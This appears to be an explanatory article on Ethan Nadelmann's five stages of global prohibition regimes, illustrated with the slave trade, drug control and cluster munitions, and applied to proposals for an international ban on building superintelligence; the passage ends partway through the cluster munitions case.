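# Nadelmann's Five Stages of Global Prohibition and the Position of Frontier AI

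## What is a global prohibition regime?

A global prohibition regime is a set of international norms, treaties and domestic criminal laws that prohibit states and private actors across most of the world from engaging in an activity. Examples include the regimes against the slave trade and drug trafficking. The political scientist Ethan Nadelmann coined the term in an article in the Autumn 1990 issue of International Organization, and scholars of international crime have used and disputed it since.

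In international relations, a regime is the set of rules, institutions and shared expectations that states build up around one issue, such as trade or whaling. Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Because a norm concerns what is appropriate, a state can break it and still show by its excuses that it exists. Their example is the United States explaining why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do without a growing norm against mines.

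Nadelmann (1990), in *Global prohibition regimes*, wrote that scholars had paid strikingly little attention to how norms arise and spread between countries. He studied norms that ban an activity in both international law and the criminal law of individual states. His abstract lists piracy, slavery, counterfeiting, drug trafficking, the hijacking of aircraft and the killing of endangered animals. A blog post of reading notes, *Nadelman* (2008) (the title misspells the name), reproduces long passages of the article and adds prostitution and the pursuit of criminals on another state's territory. The last case is unusual because the offender is a government that sends its agents over a border to seize a suspect. Nadelmann thought most of these regimes had developed through four or five similar stages, starting from a time when most societies found the activity acceptable under certain conditions.

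Sixteen years later he reworked the theory with Peter Andreas, a political scientist at Brown University, in *Policing the Globe* (Andreas and Nadelmann, 2006). The first chapter covers piracy, slavery, prostitution, drugs and endangered species, then looks at newer prohibitions. The rest is a history of international policing in Europe and the United States. Andreas and Nadelmann argue that Western powers have spent generations exporting their own definitions of crime, partly for gain and partly to spread their morals. They call the familiar explanation, that police began to work across borders because criminals did, incomplete at best. Phillip Smith's *Book Review* (2007), in the newsletter Drug War Chronicle, supports their point by noting that drug trafficking and money laundering, which now take up so much international police work, were not crimes a century earlier.

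Nadelmann has spent much of his career working against one of the regimes he describes. He wrote *Cops Across Borders*, a study of American law enforcement abroad, and founded the Drug Policy Alliance, which campaigns for drug reform. Any bias this gives him does not seem to have made him optimistic. Smith reports that the 2006 book predicts drug prohibition will survive its failures because governments value it as a symbol of moral disapproval.

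### Prohibition, regulation and police cooperation

The introduction to *Regulating Global Security*, a volume of case studies that starts from Nadelmann's concept, restates his definition. The norms may be explicit or implicit. They apply to both states and private actors, spread through international law and domestic criminal law together, and have some process of enforcement.

Treaties on transnational crime are enforced through national law. As the legal scholar Neil Boister explains, conventions such as the 1988 Vienna convention on drug trafficking oblige each party to make the listed activities crimes under its own law and to adopt procedures for cooperating with the other parties. National police and courts then enforce those laws. Each state keeps control of its own criminal law, so it depends on other states whenever the offender is abroad. Such treaties can attract very wide membership.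 By 2005, 180 states had joined the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs. Declarations that create no such duties matter much less. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, judged most of the UN General Assembly's resolutions on transnational crime to be vague and irrelevant.

A global prohibition regime is an attempt to get the same conduct treated as a crime nearly everywhere. Police cooperation between two countries has a narrower reach. Their governments may agree to share evidence or hand over suspects, and the agreement may work well, but it does not change the law in any other country.

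A prohibition forbids an activity, while regulation allows it under conditions such as testing or licensing. Krimpedia's *Comparative Law*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of criminology, distinguishes the two by whether access is the rule and refusal the exception, or the reverse. Tobacco control is regulation by this test, because adults can lawfully buy tobacco even though governments tax it, restrict where shops may sell it and warn people against using it. A ban with a narrow exemption for medicine or research is still a prohibition, because access remains the exception.

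An international treaty can therefore either prohibit an activity or only regulate it, so the existence of a treaty does not prove that there is a prohibition. *Change is Possible*, by Paoli, Greenfield and Reuter, found that the key principle of international drug control was regulation until 1961, although most people would name drug control as the model of a global prohibition. For decades, states signed agreements about opium while leaving much of the trade lawful.

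*Regulating Global Security* turns the distinction into a scale. A strong prohibition regime greatly reduces the activity. A weak one has criminal laws, policing and coordinating treaties in place across much of the world, but defiant or feeble states and criminal organizations keep the activity going. Regulatory regimes can also be strong or weak. Last on the scale is the "nonregime", where governments discuss an issue as a security threat but reach no multilateral agreement on it. The scale is a simplification, since prohibition regimes also have regulatory effects, as the volume itself notes, but it helps distinguish how strict a rule is from how well it works.

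### Why states build such regimes

Nadelmann found two main inducements. The first is practical. When one government outlaws a trade and enforces the ban, the traders move their ships, money or workshops across the border, where its police have no authority. The government can ask its neighbour for help or sign a treaty with it, but the traders then move again, to a country that lacks the money to chase them or sees no reason to. Each cross-border case is slow and expensive even when every government involved is willing to help. Because every country without the law is a refuge for the traders, the first government has good reason to want the same law everywhere.

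All this explains why a government would want help suppressing an activity, but not why it wanted to suppress the activity in the first place, particularly one it had long tolerated or profited from.

The second inducement is meant to fill that gap. It consists of moral and emotional factors that Nadelmann described as "related to neither political nor economic advantage". These include humanitarian sentiment and individual conscience, but also fear, prejudice, paternalism and the urge to convert others. The theory applies whether or not a given prohibition is wise or just, so it covers campaigns that nearly everyone now admires as well as some that many people regret.

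Nadelmann partly accepted the sceptical view that states prohibit what it suits them to prohibit and add moral justifications afterwards. In a passage that *Nadelman* quotes, he accepted that the strongest states usually shape international regimes to suit their own economic and political interests, and claimed only that moral factors can also play an important part. This claim is hard to test because moral and self-interested motives seldom appear separately. Finnemore and Sikkink doubt that anyone could explain the people who promote new norms without mentioning empathy, altruism or commitment to an idea. But they make the two kinds of motive harder to distinguish by adding that many such people act on a new understanding of their interests, not against them. The founders of the Red Cross, for example, had to convince military leaders that protecting the wounded was compatible with their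 war aims.

Neither inducement guarantees that a prohibition will work. According to Nadelmann, success depends on how committed states are, what they spend, and how vulnerable the activity is to enforcement. Technology can increase or reduce that vulnerability over time. Inspectors can more easily detect an activity that needs a large, conspicuous installation than one that fits in a suitcase.

### Moral entrepreneurs

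A moral entrepreneur is a person or group that works to persuade others, often across borders, that an activity is wrong and must be stopped. The term comes from the sociology of deviance. Howard S. Becker used it in *Outsiders* (1963) to explain the American federal law of 1937 against marijuana. In his account, the public was largely indifferent, and it took somebody's "initiative and enterprise" to get the law passed. Becker counted those who enforce rules as moral entrepreneurs, along with those who create them. An agency that exists to enforce a ban has its own reasons to want the ban kept or widened.

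Nadelmann applied the idea to international politics, describing "transnational moral entrepreneurs" who engage in "moral proselytism". Finnemore and Sikkink, who prefer the term "norm entrepreneur", cite the Genevan banker Henry Dunant as an example. His experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 changed his life. He helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and the campaign produced the first Geneva Convention. Dunant aimed to protect medical staff and wounded soldiers, so his case differs somewhat from the prohibitions on slavery or drugs, but the method is the same.

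Much of that method consists of finding words that make a familiar practice look wrong. Norm entrepreneurs use such words to call attention to an issue, and sometimes to create it. They always have to compete with existing norms. The commanders whom Dunant's circle approached, for example, already had a norm that captured medical personnel and supplies were spoils of war, to use as they saw fit. Facts help in such disputes, though emotion and moral conviction may matter as much. Some campaigners also break existing rules on purpose to be noticed, as British suffragettes did when they chained themselves to fences and went on hunger strike.

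Moral entrepreneurs usually lack power over governments. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that networks of campaigning organizations can rarely coerce a powerful state, so they have to persuade it. They generally need some states to take up the cause before it can go much further.

### What the successful norms share

Near the end of his article, Nadelmann wrote that norms that grow into global prohibition regimes typically mirror the criminal laws of the states that have dominated global society and target activities that in some way cross national borders.

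The second of these follows from the practical inducement. Nearly every society condemns incest, but states have little to coordinate because incest in one country creates little work for the police of another. They have more to coordinate on piracy, which does create work for the police of other countries.

The first feature is the backing of a sponsoring power, meaning a state strong enough to press the prohibition on others. A prohibition tends to spread when such a state already has the rule at home, as Britain did against the slave trade and the United States did against drugs. Zagaris (2007), in *Book Review*, highlights the phrase "coercive co-optation and hegemonic leadership" for what *Policing the Globe* describes. A holdout state, one that refuses to join and practises the activity itself, can badly weaken a regime, whose success then depends largely on whether other states can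 make the holdout comply.

Norms sometimes spread without the strongest states. The United States refused to join the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel land mines, but the norm still spread widely. Women's suffrage began in New Zealand, Australia and Finland, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later. But suffrage involves no cross-border policing, and the land-mine treaty did not bind a major military power, so these cases qualify Nadelmann's first feature without overturning it.

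*Defining Crimes in a Global Age* (2020), a law article on how countries come to share definitions of crime, makes two criticisms that are more damaging. Scholars of prohibition regimes tend to look at who has joined a treaty, which is easy to see, and neglect what officials and courts in each country then do with it, which varies enormously. They also tend to treat each state as a single actor, when in practice ministries, professions and interest groups fight over what "the American position" is before anyone promotes it abroad. Both points seem right, and the second matters most while a prohibition is still only a proposal and its potential sponsor is undecided.

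### Why the question now arises for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A model can drop out of this category within a year as more capable ones appear. Superintelligence means AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, although definitions vary across laws and campaigns.

People now ask whether building superintelligence could become a prohibited activity, because AI has advanced quickly and some of those who fear the result want a ban. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) reports that in late 2025 roughly 68,000 people had signed a public statement calling for one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a full draft treaty whose first article would require each party to forgo superintelligence and prevent its development at home.

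The reasoning behind such proposals is often close to Nadelmann's practical inducement. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building superintelligence, warns that a developer can generally avoid a local prohibition by moving elsewhere. It also separates the AI development that governments should forbid, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from the development that they should only manage, and calls for the forbidden part to be defined as precisely as possible. A precise definition is hard to write. The draft treaty also forbids activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, on the ground that nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it, and such a clause could cover a good deal of frontier AI development.

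Others prefer regulation. *From Slaves to Synths?* suggests that prohibition alone rarely halts the spread of a technology, which may move underground or offshore. It describes a middle course of licences for high-risk systems and an international oversight body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The 2025 statement does call for a prohibition, but a less final one than the bans on piracy and slavery. It would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

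## What happens at each of the five stages?

Nadelmann found "a common evolutionary pattern consisting of four or five stages" in most global prohibition regimes, including those against piracy, slavery and drug trafficking. He and Andreas restated the scheme on pages 20 to 22 of *Policing the Globe*. *Banning Evil* (Garcia 2012) closely paraphrased those pages before applying the scheme to the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area.

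Garcia wrote that the pattern usually has five stages. In Nadelmann's older and more careful version, a successful campaign leads to criminal laws and coordinated policing, and only some regimes then make the activity rare. A regime that stops at stage four, as drug prohibition has so far, still fits the pattern.

Public opinion of the activity, government conduct, criminal law, and the amount of the activity all change over the five stages, but they do not change together. Short summaries tend to cover only opinion and law, which makes the sequence look tidier than it is.

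### Stage one: legitimacy

In stage one, most societies accept the activity as "entirely legitimate under certain conditions", as Nadelmann put it, and only with respect to particular groups. A country that approves of raiding enemy merchant ships may hang a sailor who raids its own, and a people that enslaves foreigners may forbid the enslavement of its own members. Governments may also license the activity, tax it and punish those who practise it without permission, but it remains legitimate because the permitted form is normal and respectable.

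States are often the "principal protagonists and abettors" of the activity. Protagonists send out their own ships, while abettors commission private ships or protect them and take a share of the profit. A government can give up its own ships and still help private ones, and many governments do something like this in stage two.

According to Garcia's paraphrase, any limits in stage one come from bilateral treaties or political caution. A king might order his captains to leave one neighbour's ships alone because he has signed a treaty with that neighbour or fears its navy. The order protects nobody else and will probably not outlast the treaty or the fear. A moral norm would protect the ships of every nation, including those too weak to retaliate. To tell whether a government's restraint reflects a moral norm, one has to look at whom it protects and what reason officials give. The opponents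 in stage one are mostly victims and rivals defending themselves.

Garcia adds that moral notions and evolving international norms play no role at this stage. That is probably too absolute, since somebody has to hold a moral objection before it can spread. Her own case also fits the claim poorly, because her discussion of stage one includes the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty among many states meant to protect soldiers from inhumane injuries and civilians from accidental harm. But she notes that no rule restricted the production, use or transfer of cluster munitions before the 2008 treaty. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that moral norms about similar activities may exist during stage one, even in treaties, but none yet covers the activity in question.

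### Stage two: redefinition

In stage two, people start to describe the activity as a problem and an evil, though it may be the same as it was a generation earlier. Nadelmann wrote that these people are generally international legal scholars, religious groups and other moral entrepreneurs.

Whether an activity is seen as a "problem" or an "evil" affects what a government is likely to do next. Governments manage problems by setting limits and sending inspectors, but they are under more pressure to end an evil. Andreas and Nadelmann, in a passage Garcia quotes, wrote that global prohibition regimes, like many criminal laws, "seek not to regulate but to ban", on the assumption that certain activities are evil. Critics who complain only that people carry on an activity carelessly are describing a problem, and better rules might satisfy them. On a strict reading, redefinition has happened once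 a substantial body of critics objects to the activity however carefully anyone does it. Nadelmann does not spell this out, and in practice the same critic often makes both complaints.

The activity is redefined during this stage, and governments' "explicit" involvement in it gradually loses legitimacy. A government may stop taking part openly because it can no longer defend doing so, yet leave private traders alone, and those traders may be breaking no law. In Garcia's paraphrase, officials still accept the activity to some degree at this stage, or even serve as its guarantors. For example, a state might sell its own ships but keep its harbours open to the trade, enforce the traders' contracts in its courts and collect duty on the cargo.

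In Nadelmann's sequence, state participation in the activity loses its respectability before private participation becomes a crime, though one might expect the reverse. He doesn't explain this order in describing the stages, but two reasons seem likely. A government answers to other governments for what it does openly, but it can disown a private trader. It would also have trouble prosecuting merchants for something its own officials were doing in public.

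The change often shows first in how officials talk. They begin to make excuses for what they used to defend confidently, or they promise restraint in a particular place. In July 2007, for example, NATO stated that it would not use cluster munitions in Afghanistan because of possible humanitarian effects and breaches of the laws of war. The statement covered only one war, and NATO members still had stocks of the weapons, but it is some evidence of a change in what the alliance felt able to do openly.

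Stage two has no clear end because the activity loses legitimacy gradually. Sermons and scholarly condemnations can come decades before any government changes its conduct, so anyone who judges by these alone will think the stage is complete much too early.

### Stage three: campaign

In stage three, supporters of a prohibition "begin to agitate actively" for all states to suppress and criminalize the activity and for international conventions against it. A campaign to outlaw the activity in one country is a national reform movement, and it reaches stage three only when its supporters seek the same law in every other country.

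Stage three also requires a demand for criminalization, which can be missing even when campaigners and governments work very hard for a treaty, because the treaty might only regulate. Garcia recounts that between 2006 and 2008 states held two sets of talks on cluster munitions at once, one to regulate the weapons and one to ban them. By Nadelmann's description, only the effort to ban them could count towards stage three, even though the talks on regulation included all the major producers and users and the more important military powers.

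Andreas and Nadelmann put governments on both sides of this stage, though summaries often present it as a contest between activists and governments. They say the proponents include states that typically have hegemonic influence in the issue area, meaning they dominate it enough that others follow their lead. A state can have this influence without being a great power in general. It might dominate world shipping, or the manufacture of some chemical, and have little weight elsewhere. The word "typically" leaves open whether a campaign can succeed without a sponsoring power.

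Proponents' tools range from diplomatic pressure and public campaigning to military intervention. Private groups mostly have to rely on persuasion, since they cannot, for example, send a navy to stop another country's slave ships. Once a powerful state joins them, other states may agree to a ban because they fear the consequences of refusing, without necessarily coming to think the activity is wrong. They may sign the convention and then do little to carry it out, which is one source of the weak enforcement that Nadelmann and Andreas describe in stage four.

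During this stage, some countries ban the activity and others allow it. Governments that have banned it now have the practical reason Nadelmann identified for seeking a wider ban, because traders can move to a neighbouring country where it is still legal. He also remarks that successful norms mirror the criminal laws of dominant states, which suggests that at least one powerful country usually has such a law before the regime takes shape.

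He does not say in his outline which stage these early national laws belong to. In her article, Garcia discusses Belgium's 2006 ban on cluster munitions under stage two, as part of the change in how people saw the weapons, and again under stage three, as a result of campaigning by Belgian organizations against strong resistance from arms manufacturers. Both placements are reasonable, because an early national ban is evidence that the activity has lost its respectability in one country and also gives campaigners a model to take abroad.

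Andreas and Nadelmann warned that an international moral consensus against an activity is not enough to create a regime. Governments may agree that the activity is evil but be unwilling to commit resources to a treaty, or see no need for one because the activity stays within borders. Nadelmann wrote that stage four begins "if the efforts of the regime proponents prove successful". This is true but gives little help in identifying when the stage begins, because success here consists mostly of the criminal laws and conventions that make up stage four.

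### Stage four: criminalization

Nadelmann wrote that in stage four, criminal laws and police action deal with the activity "throughout much of the world", and international institutions and conventions coordinate the effort. Garcia describes this as the stage when the prohibition regime fully exists. By now most governments officially condemn the activity, including many that once practised it. Police officers, customs inspectors and prosecutors have taken over much of the work against it from preachers and campaigners.

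Nadelmann's description of stage four includes police action, so neither an unenforced statute nor a treaty alone would be enough. Almost a hundred states signed the cluster munitions convention in December 2008, and it came into force in August 2010. Garcia warned that Nadelmann's framework was only partly useful for her case, because it gives criminal law a strong part in forming a regime and this element was "perhaps still absent" from the new one. She still called the result a global prohibition regime, using the term more loosely than Nadelmann did. If she was right about the criminal law, the ban did not meet his description of stage four in 2012, whatever its moral force.

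Laws can still fail in stage four. Some states lack the political will to carry out their obligations, others lack the legal or financial capacity, and criminal organizations continue the activity. A very large illegal market can therefore persist, sometimes for generations. States without the capacity need different treatment from those without the will. A government that cannot afford patrol boats may welcome a gift of them, while one that quietly profits from the trade may accept the boats and leave them in port. The list of parties to the treaty shows which states have refused to join, but it doesn't distinguish members that enforce the treaty from those that don't.

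### Stage five: residual enforcement

Some regimes reach a fifth stage, in which the activity has become much less common, "persisting only on a small scale and in obscure locations". The laws may be the same as in stage four, and police still have to enforce them against whoever is left. The stages differ in how much of the activity remains, but Nadelmann set no figure for how far it has to fall. Measuring it is also hard because people hide what is illegal, and a low count may mean that they have stopped or that they have become better at hiding.

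According to Nadelmann, whether a regime gets this far depends primarily on the nature of the activity and its "susceptibility to criminal justice measures". His abstract also includes the commitment and spending of states as factors. The two statements are compatible because commitment and money do much to create laws and police across the world, but once most countries have them, differences between prohibitions come increasingly from the activity itself.

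How well a prohibition can be enforced depends partly on whether the police learn that a crime has happened. Victims usually tell them. A hijacked airliner has passengers, an owner and air traffic controllers looking for it, but when one adult sells heroin to another, both want the sale to go through and neither will report it. Enforcement also depends on how easily the police can find the offenders or their goods. A whaling fleet is easier to find than a packet of powder, and whalers have to go where the whales are, while a drug dealer can move to another street. Demand matters too, because when the police arrest one seller, buyers who still want the product will pay somebody else to take the risk.

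Offences that leave no witness or trace are difficult to police, and moral disapproval does little to change that. It may persuade some people to give up the activity, and it helps keep enforcement budgets high.

Technology can change both an activity and the means of policing it. In counterfeiting, one of the activities in Nadelmann's article, cheap colour printers let people who could never have engraved a plate make crude forgeries, and banknote designers responded with holograms and inks that an ordinary printer cannot reproduce. A trade that once required a shop can also move to telephones and couriers. Nadelmann wrote that such influences operate "over time", which suggests that stage five need not be permanent. An activity that police had nearly eliminated could become common again if it became cheaper or easier to hide.

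### Stage markers

A stage marker is an observable fact that separates one stage from the next. Nadelmann described each stage, but his passage on the stages gives no criteria for telling when an activity has moved to the next. The markers in the table are therefore an interpretation of his text. Stage two has two rows because an activity can meet one half of the description long before the other.

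| Stage | Question to ask | Evidence that answers yes |
|---|---|---|
| One: legitimacy | Do most states allow the activity under at least some conditions, and do any take part openly? | Laws or licences that permit it; public funding or state programmes; limits that rest on bargains or caution |
| Two: redefinition of the activity | Do scholars, religious bodies or other moral entrepreneurs in several countries condemn the activity itself? | Public statements that call it wrong even when people do it carefully |
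| Two: loss of legitimacy for governments | Have governments that took part openly begun to withdraw or make excuses? | Official renunciations; cancelled state programmes; denials where officials used to boast |
| Three: campaign | Do proponents press all states to make the activity a crime? | An organized demand for criminal laws everywhere and for a convention; governments that promote such a convention abroad |
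| Four: criminalization | Do criminal laws and policing cover much of the world, with treaties and institutions to coordinate them? | Penal statutes in many regions; arrests and prosecutions; a convention in force and a body that supports it |
| Five: residual enforcement | Has the activity become rare under the prohibition? | A large and lasting fall in reliable estimates; remaining cases that are small and remote |

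None of these questions has an exact threshold. Careful readers could disagree about whether sixty states amount to "much of the world", and it helps to ask which sixty. If nearly all the activity takes place in five countries, criminal laws in sixty others will change little, and a law in one of the five may matter more than those sixty laws combined.

The answers may also come out of order. Campaigners can demand a worldwide ban while governments still openly practise the activity, so the stage three row gets a yes and the second row for stage two gets a no. Nadelmann claimed only that most regimes share a common pattern, which allows for such cases. Reporting each answer separately is then more informative than choosing one overall stage number, because demanding a ban is much easier than getting a government to give up something it values.

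## How did past prohibitions move through the stages?

The Atlantic slave trade reached stage five. Drug prohibition has been at stage four for more than sixty years. A treaty banning cluster munitions is in force, but the biggest producers have never joined it. Historians can date all three cases well enough to ask what moved each from one stage to the next.

### The slave trade

In 1800 the slave trade was clearly in stage one. Slave ships crossed the Atlantic under the flags of all the seafaring European nations and the United States, and over the next ten years they landed an estimated 609,000 people in the Americas, according to *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law* (Martinez, 2008). Britain dominated the trade. British ships carried 52 percent of the people transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced more than half of the world's sugar.

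Redefinition was already under way in Britain, encouraged by religious revival and Enlightenment philosophy. In 1772 abolitionists helped James Somerset, whose owner had brought him to England from Virginia, petition a court for his release. The court freed him, holding that slavery was "so odious" that only positive law, meaning law that somebody had laid down, could justify it. Four years later a member of Parliament supporting a bill against the slave trade called the trade contrary to the laws of God and the rights of man, but the bill failed. The abolitionists concentrated on the trade because the West Indian colonies depended too heavily on slavery itself for Parliament to abolish it, and because sailors and freed slaves had publicized the horrors of the Atlantic crossing.

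In 1792 the House of Commons passed a bill to abolish the slave trade, but the House of Lords blocked it. The French Revolution then frightened Britain's ruling classes into cracking down on political agitation, and the petitions and public meetings stopped for almost a decade.

War with France gave the abolitionists a chance to restrict the slave trade. In 1806 they backed a bill that forbade British subjects to trade in slaves with the colonies of France and its allies, and presented it as a national security measure. It passed the Commons easily. When opponents sent the Lords a petition from Manchester with some 400 signatures, the abolitionists replied within hours with another from the city with more than 2,300. Parliament banned the whole trade early in 1807. By then the war and a slave revolt in Haiti had weakened France's sugar colonies, so British planters had less to fear from competitors.

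Historians have long argued over whether Britain opposed the slave trade out of self-interest. Eric Williams claimed in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the West Indian plantations were already in decline and that industrialists wanted slavery gone. Later research contradicted him by showing that the decline began well after abolition. Martinez cites an estimate that suppressing the slave trade cost Britain nearly two percent of its national income every year from 1807 to 1867.

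That estimate comes from Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999). The paper finds that the abolitionists accepted such costs mainly from a religious urge to impose their morals on others and to reform British society, rather than from selfless cosmopolitanism. It attributes their success to the fragile balance of power in British politics and finds that influences from abroad had no important effect. This fits Nadelmann's remark about the compulsion to proselytize, but suggests that a sponsoring power may take up a cause for reasons that have little to do with the rest of the world.

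Stage three followed almost at once because, as Nadelmann describes, Britain's ban would only shift the slave trade to other nations' ships if those nations kept trading. The West Indian planters, who had most strongly opposed the 1807 act, now wanted Britain to suppress everyone else's trade, since rival colonies could still buy new slaves and the planters' own colonies could not. Other governments showed little interest. Portugal's foreign minister replied to a British approach in 1807 that it would be "utterly impracticable" even to discourage the trade.

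Britain therefore began with force, claiming a wartime right to search ships at sea and using it to seize slave ships. In 1808 a British warship captured the *Amedie*, an American ship carrying 105 slaves from Africa to Cuba. The appeal court admitted that Britain could not legislate for other countries, but it presumed the trade unlawful unless positive law allowed it, and put the burden of proof on whoever claimed the ship. Helfman (2006), in *The Court of Vice Admiralty at Sierra Leone*, argues that one British court on the African coast, together with the navy and privateers, forced the great slaving powers to negotiate.

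Britain had the right to search foreign ships only in wartime, so after 1815 it needed other states' consent to search their ships for slaves. From 1817 it signed treaties that set up courts with judges from different countries to rule on captured ships. These courts heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people. By the early 1840s more than twenty nations had signed treaties against the slave trade, including all the Atlantic maritime powers.

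Many countries did little at first to enforce their bans on the slave trade. The United States banned the trade in 1807 but devoted few resources to stopping slavers under its flag. Brazil made the trade a crime in 1831 and had to pass another law in 1850. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* cites the 1831 law to dispute a popular account in which Britain simply sent a gunboat and Brazil gave way. Martinez argues that neither coercion nor treaties would have been enough alone, and that the trade ended only when attitudes inside the trading countries changed enough for them to enforce their own laws. By the late 1860s, ships were carrying only a few hundred slaves a year across the Atlantic.

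These dates put the Atlantic trade in stage four from around 1840 and in stage five less than thirty years later. The East African trade was still going on, however, and the broad multilateral treaties came later, so a prohibition can evidently be nearly complete in one region before it is global. In the Brussels Act of 1890, European powers, the United States and several other states agreed to suppress the slave trade inside Africa as well as at sea. The Slavery Convention of 1926, concluded under the League of Nations, also covered slavery itself, which it defined as a condition in which one person exercises powers of ownership over another. Its parties committed to abolish slavery progressively and to punish offences severely.

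Stage five, in which an activity survives only as a small remnant in obscure places, describes the fate of slave ships well but forced labour poorly. No government now defends slavery, and the legal ownership of people on the scale of 1800 has mostly disappeared. But the International Labour Organization estimated in 2005 that 12.3 million people were in forced labour and similar conditions, which is too many to be a small remnant.

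### Drug control

In the nineteenth century, opium was an ordinary commodity and an important source of public revenue. Buxton (2008), in *The Historical Foundations of the Narcotic Drug Control Regime*, reports that exports from British India rose from 127 metric tons in 1800 to 6,372 in 1857, and that opium supplied 11 percent of the colonial government's revenue. Chinese emperors had banned the drug in 1729 and again in 1799, long before the campaign against opium became international. British merchants smuggled it in anyway. Britain, the strongest naval power of the time, sent warships to defend them, and after two wars China had to legalize the trade.

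People in Europe and America bought these drugs as medicines and tonics. Bayer sold heroin for bronchial complaints, and in the 1890s the Sears Roebuck catalogue offered a syringe and a vial of cocaine for $1.50.

Christian groups in Britain and India campaigned against the opium trade for about thirty years before the United States took any interest. They called it a "trade in misery", which is stage two language, but they did not persuade the British government to withdraw from it. In 1895 a royal commission reported that opium problems in India were comparatively rare, and the trade continued.

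The transition began after the United States defeated Spain in 1898 and took over the Philippines, where the Spanish had set up opium shops, 190 of them in Manila alone. The American governor, William Howard Taft, decided to let the sales continue and spend the proceeds on education, which outraged missionaries. Charles Brent, the Episcopal bishop of Manila, and Wilbur Crafts, who led the main American missionary organization, pressed Washington for an inquiry, which Brent then led. In 1903 his commission recommended keeping only medical use legal, and the government phased out other use in the islands over three years.

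Brent and Crafts then argued that the new rules would fail unless other countries cut the supply. At their urging, the United States convened a conference in Shanghai in 1909, which marks the start of stage three. The delegates had no power to bind their governments, and most did not want a ban. Britain and the Netherlands were willing to regulate opium but thought prohibition would only create a black market.

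The American delegation was also in an awkward position because its own country had hardly any federal drug law. Congress banned imports of opium for smoking in 1909, partly because the United States would otherwise have had no credibility abroad. Nadelmann says successful norms mirror the criminal laws of dominant states, but here the dominant state wrote its law to match its diplomacy. Some of the support for that law came from prejudice, which Nadelmann lists among the moral and emotional factors behind prohibitions. Hamilton Wright, who headed the American delegation, worked with newspapers to alarm white readers about cocaine use among black Americans.

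The Hague convention of 1912 made medical need the only legitimate ground for making, trading and using opiates and cocaine. It set no targets, had no body to oversee it and required unanimous approval. Only China, the Netherlands, the United States, Honduras and Norway ratified it before the First World War interrupted the effort. In 1919 the victors revived the convention by tying its ratification to the Versailles peace settlement, so some countries accepted drug control as part of the peace terms.

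For the next forty years the system mostly regulated a lawful trade. A convention of 1925 required import certificates and export permits for each shipment, and another in 1931 fixed the world's annual manufacture in advance from estimates of medical need. Officials had found a serious leak. Legitimate demand for drugs made from opium and cocaine in the late 1920s was about 39 tons a year, but licensed factories had also exported a hundred tons of opiates to unknown destinations. The controls did reduce supply. Lawful heroin production fell from 20,000 pounds in 1926 to 2,200 in 1931, and world opium production fell from 41,624 tons in 1907 to 16,653 in 1934. (Buxton calls the second of these a decline of 82 percent, but her tonnages give 60.)

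A 1936 convention called for prison sentences for traffickers, but the United States refused to join because it thought the text was too weak. The Second World War gave the United States more influence, and in 1943 it got the European colonial powers to promise not to reopen their opium monopolies in territories recovered from Japan.

The best date for stage four is 1961, the year of the Single Convention. According to Sweenie (2014), in *The Relationship between Norms and Hegemony*, it was the first of the agreements to explicitly prohibit non-medical trade and production. Paoli and colleagues also found that regulation had been the governing principle until then. The convention gave countries 15 years to phase out opium poppies and 25 to phase out coca. The 1988 convention added a list of offences that every party had to put into its own law, with rules on extradition, money laundering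 and asset seizure. By 2014 it had 189 parties.

*The Secret of Worldwide Drug Prohibition* (Levine, 2002) reports that every country in the world had drug prohibition, though most Americans he asked guessed a quarter or a half. The laws varied greatly in severity. A first offender in the United States faced at least five years in prison for possessing five grams of crack cocaine, while Dutch cafés could sell small amounts of cannabis under police supervision, although the sale remained formally illegal. Levine attributes much of the spread to American pressure, but he adds that governments of every kind found prohibition useful because it gave them more police and military power and gave politicians something to blame for other problems.

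Nadelmann also describes how American prohibitionists tried and failed to spread the ban on alcohol to other countries during the 1920s. Their campaign had the same powerful country behind it as the campaign against narcotics, and some of the same people. Harry Anslinger, for example, who ran the federal drug agency for thirty years, had started as an alcohol prohibition official. But European governments were willing to accept laws against narcotics and not alcohol. A sponsoring power evidently needs a cause that other governments are at least half willing to adopt.

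Nadelmann argued that a prohibition's success depends mainly on how vulnerable the activity is to policing, which explains drug control's failure to reach stage five better than lack of effort does. The American federal drug budget rose from $1.8 billion in 1981 to $12.5 billion in 1993, yet Buxton wrote in 2008 that the cultivation, production and consumption of illicit drugs were at an all-time high. Inspectors in the 1930s could count what licensed factories made, but not what came out of hidden laboratories and remote fields. Chemists also kept producing substances that the treaties did not cover, so states needed a new convention in 1971 for amphetamines, barbiturates and hallucinogens, and controls on drug ingredients in 1988.

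Buxton thinks the policy itself may be doing more harm than good, and some governments have begun to loosen it. In 2006 Andreas and Nadelmann saw the consensus on marijuana crumbling, as Smith notes in his review. Uruguay and Canada have since legalized recreational cannabis without leaving the 1961 convention.

### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions moved through the stages much faster. Denise Garcia's *Banning Evil*, which applied the model to them in 2012, starts when they were a normal part of major arsenals. They made up 80 percent of American artillery ammunition, and the United States, Russia and China were the biggest producers. The weapons had already done great harm, most of all in Laos between 1965 and 1973, and the Red Cross and other organizations had objected for years without getting a ban.

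Garcia identifies the 2006 war in Lebanon as the "shock event" that prompted the treaty. Israel fired as many as four million submunitions into the country, and up to a million failed to explode. They remained in fields and villages after the fighting stopped, and children were often among the victims. Campaigners now had a recent, well-documented case of harm that continued while diplomats negotiated.

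However, the war cannot have caused everything she attributes to it. She says it catalysed both Belgium's ban and the Norwegian government's support for a treaty, but Belgium passed its law in March 2006, and in autumn 2005 Norway elected the government that later backed a ban, both before the war. The war more likely gave urgency to a cause that already had a national law and a potential sponsor.

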